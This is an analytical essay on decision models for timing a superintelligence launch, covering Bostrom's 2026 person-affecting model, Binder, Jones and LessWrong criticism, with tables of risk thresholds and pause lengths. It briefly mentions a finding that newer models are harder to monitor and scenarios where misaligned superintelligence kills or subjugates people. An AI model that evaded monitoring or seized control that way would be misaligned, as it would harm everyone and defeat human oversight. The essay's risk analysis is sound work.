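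Even that ranking isn't enough to favour speed. By the same reasoning as in Beckstead's tables, if other dangers are as likely to end humanity over the next century as AI is on arrival, research that removes about 1% of the AI risk a year justifies waiting. If AI carries a 1% risk and the other dangers carry a 10% risk over the century, research has to remove about 10% of the AI risk a year. These figures quantify McAleese's general conclusion that delay tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high relative to other risks.

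Some of the hoped-for protection may not need superintelligence. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* suggests using language models and image recognition to search public information for signs of weapons activity. It also cites a Meta AI system that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy as a hint that AI could help countries find common ground. It doesn't estimate how much either use would lower the yearly risk. If such tools lower *b*, they weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence, because each year spent waiting for it becomes safer. But *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that, with pandemics, less capable AI could raise *b* first.

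Others rely on a low *r*. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Andrew Ng called fears of an AI catastrophe "vastly overhyped" but gave no probability. With Ord's background hazard, an immediate launch is favoured if *r* is below about 0.9% when research removes 10% of the risk a year, or below about 8.6% when research removes 1%. Someone who thinks the usual estimates are several times too high can still put *r* above 0.9%.

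The philosopher Nicholas Agar combines a low *r* with a *k* close to zero during a pause. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve, such as making longer-lasting car batteries, from those with no solution in sight, such as bringing back a live tyrannosaur by time travel. Agar puts controlling superintelligence in the first group. He expects the solution to come from progress in AI, so delaying AI would delay the solution too. He calls the remaining danger very improbable but gives no number for it, and he favors speed because of AI's benefits.

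Agar expected safety to come with progress because the ability to plan and act has proved harder to build than the ability to answer questions. IBM's Watson could win a quiz show by identifying Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't plan a trip there. If AI gained the ability to plan and act gradually, people would have time to make it friendly. That is a reason to expect a low *r* when progress is slow, but a much weaker one when progress is fast. The AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to monitor also counts against assuming that control improves automatically with capability.

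Once the argument depends on benefits to the living, *b* hardly matters, and the level of risk can matter even if delay does nothing to reduce it. In Binder's model, launching immediately is best when research does nothing to reduce the risk, however high *r* is. But Greenblatt thought that a common-sense view focused on living people would favor delaying indefinitely if AI would kill more than somewhere between 5% and 20% of them on average, because they would at least get to live out their ordinary lives.

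The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people would accept even those odds. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 response to recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He guesses that they would find the question absurd and reject even a 1% chance. Anyone who would refuse a 1% risk for that prospect would surely refuse the same risk to get it one year sooner. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble on humanity's behalf without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

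## Counting the deaths of people now alive: Bostrom's 2026 model

About 170,000 people die every day. Binder's model gives these deaths no weight because humanity survives them, but Bostrom counts them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which takes the person-affecting view that he had treated as an exception in 2003. He looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest and best lives. The main danger of waiting is then ordinary death from causes such as cancer and heart disease. In his model, this risk is 25 times as large as the existential hazard that Denkenberger and Binder assumed.

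### Launch now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant rate, people live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

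A failed launch kills everyone at once. If this happens with probability *r*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *r*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any *r* below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it might not kill everyone.

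Bostrom notes that *r* can also stand for the expected share of people killed. A commenter on LessWrong, where he posted the paper, pointed out that the formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the second deal reprehensible. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable", since it shows only that life expectancy rises. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were the same.

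The limit is so high partly because it compares launching with never launching, which would leave people an average of only 40 more years. If the risk is 90% today and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, launching now gives people an average of 140 more years. Waiting ten years gives them about 757, even counting those who die during the wait.

### The threshold when waiting is possible

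To find the best date, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. A year of delay has three effects on the average person's expected lifespan:

- they gain a year of ordinary life
- with probability *m*₀ they die, and lose the (1 − *r*) / *m*₁ years that a launch would have given them on average
- research lowers the launch risk by *kr*, which is worth *kr* / *m*₁ years

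The gains equal the loss when *m*₁ + *kr* = *m*₀(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives the launch threshold:

*r*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

The optimal date in Bostrom's appendix implies the same threshold. With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1,400 and *k* at 10% a year, the threshold is 19.4%. (His tables assume that research removes exactly 10% over each full year, which gives 18.6%.) Binder's threshold at the same *k* is about 1%, so changing whose deaths count raises the acceptable risk about twentyfold. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had described as surprising how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

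Extending life after launch beyond 1,400 years would make very little difference here. Even if *m*₁ were zero and people lived forever, the threshold would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. One commenter suspected that the results depended on the 1,400-year figure, and that a lifespan of a billion years would favour immediate launch in all but extreme cases. But once life after launch is much longer than life before it, the best time to launch depends mainly on the chance of reaching that longer life, and launching too early lowers that chance.

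The next table compares the best waiting times, assuming research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last column uses Binder's formula with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| AI risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 10% | none | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
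| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving with the shorter wait and a 95% chance with the longer one. But at the model's death rate, 21% of the people now alive would die during the shorter wait and 61% during the longer one. People who agree on every risk can therefore still prefer waits that differ by 28 years.

Bostrom also varied the speed of research:

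| Risk removed each year | AI risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the cell for a 95% risk and 1% progress. The commenter who raised the 97% deal recalculated the table and found the mistake, and the formula confirms 31.4.)

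The optimal wait in the model exceeds a decade only when the initial risk is very high and research is fairly slow. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch, because 99% is above the 97% limit.

### How many people die in a year of delay

The model converts a reasonable average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, more than 200 million people would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.76% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old, so the first years of delay do much less harm than the model implies.

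The balance of gains and losses can be calculated for any current death rate. At the actual rate of 0.76% a year, the launch threshold is about 6%, a third of the model's figure. The threshold then rises as the people now alive get older. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who puts AI risk at 10% should launch immediately at a death rate of 2.5% a year, but should wait at the actual rate.

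This also explains why the model requires a year of delay to remove so much more risk than anyone in the LessWrong dispute of 2025 required. The most demanding standard in that dispute was one percentage point per year. With a 10% AI risk, the model requires 2.2 points at a 2.5% death rate, but only about 0.6 at the actual rate. Even so, a threshold of 6% is six times Binder's, so counting ordinary deaths still matters a lot.

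The commenter who found the misprint also worried that the launch date would never come. If the model's best delay is three years today, a new calculation next year, for the people alive then, might give three years again. With a constant death rate this can't happen, because the threshold stays the same while the risk keeps falling towards it. With realistic ages the launch date does slip somewhat, since newborns keep the population's death rate low, but the launch still comes when the risk reaches 6%. In a footnote, Bostrom raises the related worry that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

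### Discounting, better lives and caution

People may care less about years in the distant future, or expect those years to be better than the present ones. They may also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom added these one at a time. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, the results are:

| Assumptions | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
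| Only length of life counts | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Same, and life after launch is twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Same, and people are averse to risk | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Discounted at 3%, life after launch is ten times as good, no risk aversion | 32.4% | none | 4.1 years |

Discounting delays the launch in Bostrom's model but brings it forward in the survival-only models. The survival-only models give no value to the years before launch, so an impatient person wants to get past them. In Bostrom's model, those years are ordinary life that people already enjoy, and most of the benefit of launching is centuries away. Even a modest discount rate of 3% lowers the launch-or-never limit from 97%, the paper's most striking number, to 44%.

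If life after launch is better, the optimal launch date moves earlier again, up to a limit. At a 3% discount rate and the same pace of research, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34%. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom models this caution with a curve on which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. He took the curve's shape from studies of how people value length of life. For AI risks of 20% or more, using this curve makes the model's launch date one to two years later if research removes 10% of the risk each year, and less than half a year later if research removes 50% or more.

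### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model has assumed that superintelligence is ready to launch and that research proceeds at a steady pace. A longer version separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. Bostrom doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards they can test the real system and use it to help with their research, so he expects a "safety windfall" that soon runs out.

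In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. After AGI arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. This eliminates 30% of the risk that remained at AGI's arrival within 0.3 years and 48% within 1.3 years, but only 60% within 6.3 years. A pause of 1.3 years recurs in his results because progress slows sharply after that point.

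The best pause also depends on whether the world becomes more dangerous or healthier once AGI exists:

| AI risk today | Pause if death rate stays at 2.5% | If it doubles | If it falls to 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | none | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 1.3 years | 13.6 years |

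Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality would more likely be for the worse, because new weapons can spread faster than medicines can pass clinical trials.

He then lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI. With an initial risk of 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to obtain AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The paper's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes five years earlier than it would without speeding up, and its risk is 26% instead of 20%.

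Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would reject that rush, because at a background hazard of 0.1% a year it lowers humanity's chance of survival from 79% to 74%. A rush followed by a 6.3-year pause would not lower it, since in this scenario research removes 5% of the risk a year whether the five extra years come before AGI or late in the pause. So the case for a pause holds on both views, while the case for a rush depends on either the person-affecting view or confidence that the longer pause will happen.

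Bostrom's model assumes both the windfall and the safety of the pause itself. Its AGI adds no danger while it waits for deployment. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that stops late still has dangerous AI running in its data centres, so pauses work best early. Bostrom does consider a rise in general mortality during the pause, but even if mortality doubles, his model still gives a 1.3-year pause for risks of 50% or more.

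In practice, someone also has to carry out the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its own lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, which might cover the 3.6 months of fastest progress but not the full 1.3 years. Governments could pause for longer, but more could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.

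Bostrom's final version replaces the fixed date with tests. The decision-maker considers seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and treats them as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, someone tests the system, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario with AGI five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the pause by two years and raise the risk slightly, because systems that keep passing can launch early. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

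### Old and young

A single launch date can't suit everyone, because people's death rates differ so much. With *k* at 10%, the threshold formula gives these results for people with different numbers of years left:

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 19% |
| 70 | 12% |

A person of 80 and a child can therefore have opposite interests when the AI risk is 30%, even if they agree on the facts. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Many theories of social policy give extra weight to the worst off. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the old can't wait for better odds, and people in poor countries have fewer years left on average even though they are younger.

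The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If reaching about 70 is what matters and later years add little, the young have the most to lose, because the old have already had the years that matter. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would significantly lengthen the optimal delay. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value staying alive, but not how much anyone would value another year at age 900.

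People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later date for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In Chad Jones's version of the problem, the first prize is wealth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarizes a model he published in 2024. If AI goes well, economic growth rises to 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

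| What AI brings | γ | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 (log utility) | 33% |
| 10% growth | 2 or 3 | 2% or less |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 3 | about 25% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so rapid growth is worth a large risk. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain is limited however rich people become. Jones explains that people then need more years to enjoy what they already have more than they need a fourth flat-screen television, so the acceptable risk jumps again once AI also cures diseases.

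Bostrom's launch-or-never formula gives results similar to Jones's for the same medical benefit. If AI only halved mortality, the highest acceptable risk would be 50% without discounting and 23% at a discount rate of 3%. In both models, the hope of longer life is the main reason to accept risks of 20% or more. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly extend life, but expects it to make everyone rich, should be about as cautious as Jones's risk-averse planner.

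Jones's thought experiment compares developing AI with not developing it. Bostrom cites an extension by Houlden (2024) that adds economic growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer through a pause or investment. Both additions should lower the acceptable risk, because growth without AI reduces the loss from not developing it, and a pause offers a better option than launching now. The option to wait makes a large difference in Bostrom's own figures, where launching beats never launching at any risk below 97% but beats waiting only below 19%.

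People who count only their own lives also have good reason to spend money on safety. US policy commonly values preventing one death at about $10 million. Jones reasons that avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. He ran ten million simulations with an extinction risk between 0% and 2% and wide uncertainty about how well spending works. The best amount to spend averaged 8% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the simulations. The average rose to 21% when the risk ranged up to 10% and he still gave no weight to future generations.

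If such spending doubled *k* from 10% to 20% a year, the threshold in Bostrom's model would fall from 19% to 11%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would also shorten from about nine and a half years to under eight, so people now alive would get a launch that is both safer and earlier.

### People who do not exist yet

Most of the criticism on LessWrong concerned the person-affecting view itself. The commenter habryka compared it to the outlook of someone who will kill anybody to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. The model does justify such gambles, since under the launch-or-never formula a 3% chance of success can be enough to justify launching. Another commenter objected to the comparison, saying that many people hold person-affecting views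 for altruistic reasons and think it matters more to help people who exist than to create new happy people.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth about ethics. He sees it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and he wanted to work out what it implies. He also thought governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on services for the living than on preventing climate change. Habryka agreed that people give future generations less weight, but said this is very different from giving extinction no weight beyond the deaths it causes.

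Evidence about what people want is limited. A commenter quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction "uniquely bad" when asked in the simplest way. The same commenter argued that rising carbon emissions also suggest weak concern for the distant future, but Habryka pointed to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years.

Even a little concern for future generations can delay the launch by years. The commenter who had recalculated the delay table took Bostrom's case of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to help future generations. The launch then moves from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

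The best date for people now alive is only slightly better for them than somewhat later dates. In the same example, waiting three years instead of eight months reduces their life expectancy by less than 1% and lowers the risk to 14.6%. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future people, or doubts the person-affecting view, can therefore add a few years of delay with very little loss to people now alive.

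### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, complained that the paper counts years and quality of life but ignores much of what living people want. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for future work that might never get done.

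Häggström finds that postponement irresponsible. He calls the passage restricting the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because he thinks it lets Bostrom make reckless recommendations and then disown them as the results of a calculation. Bostrom also argues that people's concerns for one another cancel out, but Häggström thinks this misses the point because it covers only concern for people now alive. Kulveit expected readers to quote the slogan as general support for acceleration, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible, though the paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

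Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. Kulveit made a similar complaint, that the surgery comparison left the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who has the final say can still benefit from a study of the trade-offs, and that such a study can also inform humanity's choice, whoever ought to make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who would refuse the operation and has to undergo it with everybody else.

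### Who gets the extra years

In the model, everyone gains the 1,400 years. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got them. That would add about four hours to the average person's life expectancy, and launching would lower the average if the risk of universal death exceeded about one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity benefited, the launch-or-never limit would be 77%, and if one person in a hundred did, it would be 25%. Even these limits count the beneficiaries' gain as compensation for a risk that everyone else bears. Bostrom acknowledges that the country or company that develops AGI might benefit most, but leaves this question outside the paper's scope.

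Death is also the worst outcome in the model. The commenter cousin_it thought a near miss at alignment might instead leave most people in permanent servitude, for example if a few powerful people kept control of the AI. If a failed launch gave people 1,400 years as bad as present life is good, the launch-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

### Medicine without superintelligence

People now alive might also get longer lives without taking the gamble. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since most people could expect to live that long. In the threshold formula, a medical advance that raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 200 would lower the acceptable risk from 19% to 4%.

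A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such an advance is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. His main tables hold the death rate constant until launch, so the short waits in them depend partly on ordinary medicine making little progress against ageing. Less powerful AI could change that by speeding up medical research even while superintelligence is on hold, and Bostrom gives this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

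Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked half the time and everyone used it, waiting would do roughly half as much harm and the threshold would fall to about 10%. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing techniques already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up, and he expects better medicine to meet less resistance than cryonics. His dangers of waiting also include wars and pandemics that humanity would survive but that could kill many people now alive. He wrote that if people could become safe from both ordinary death and such disasters, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.
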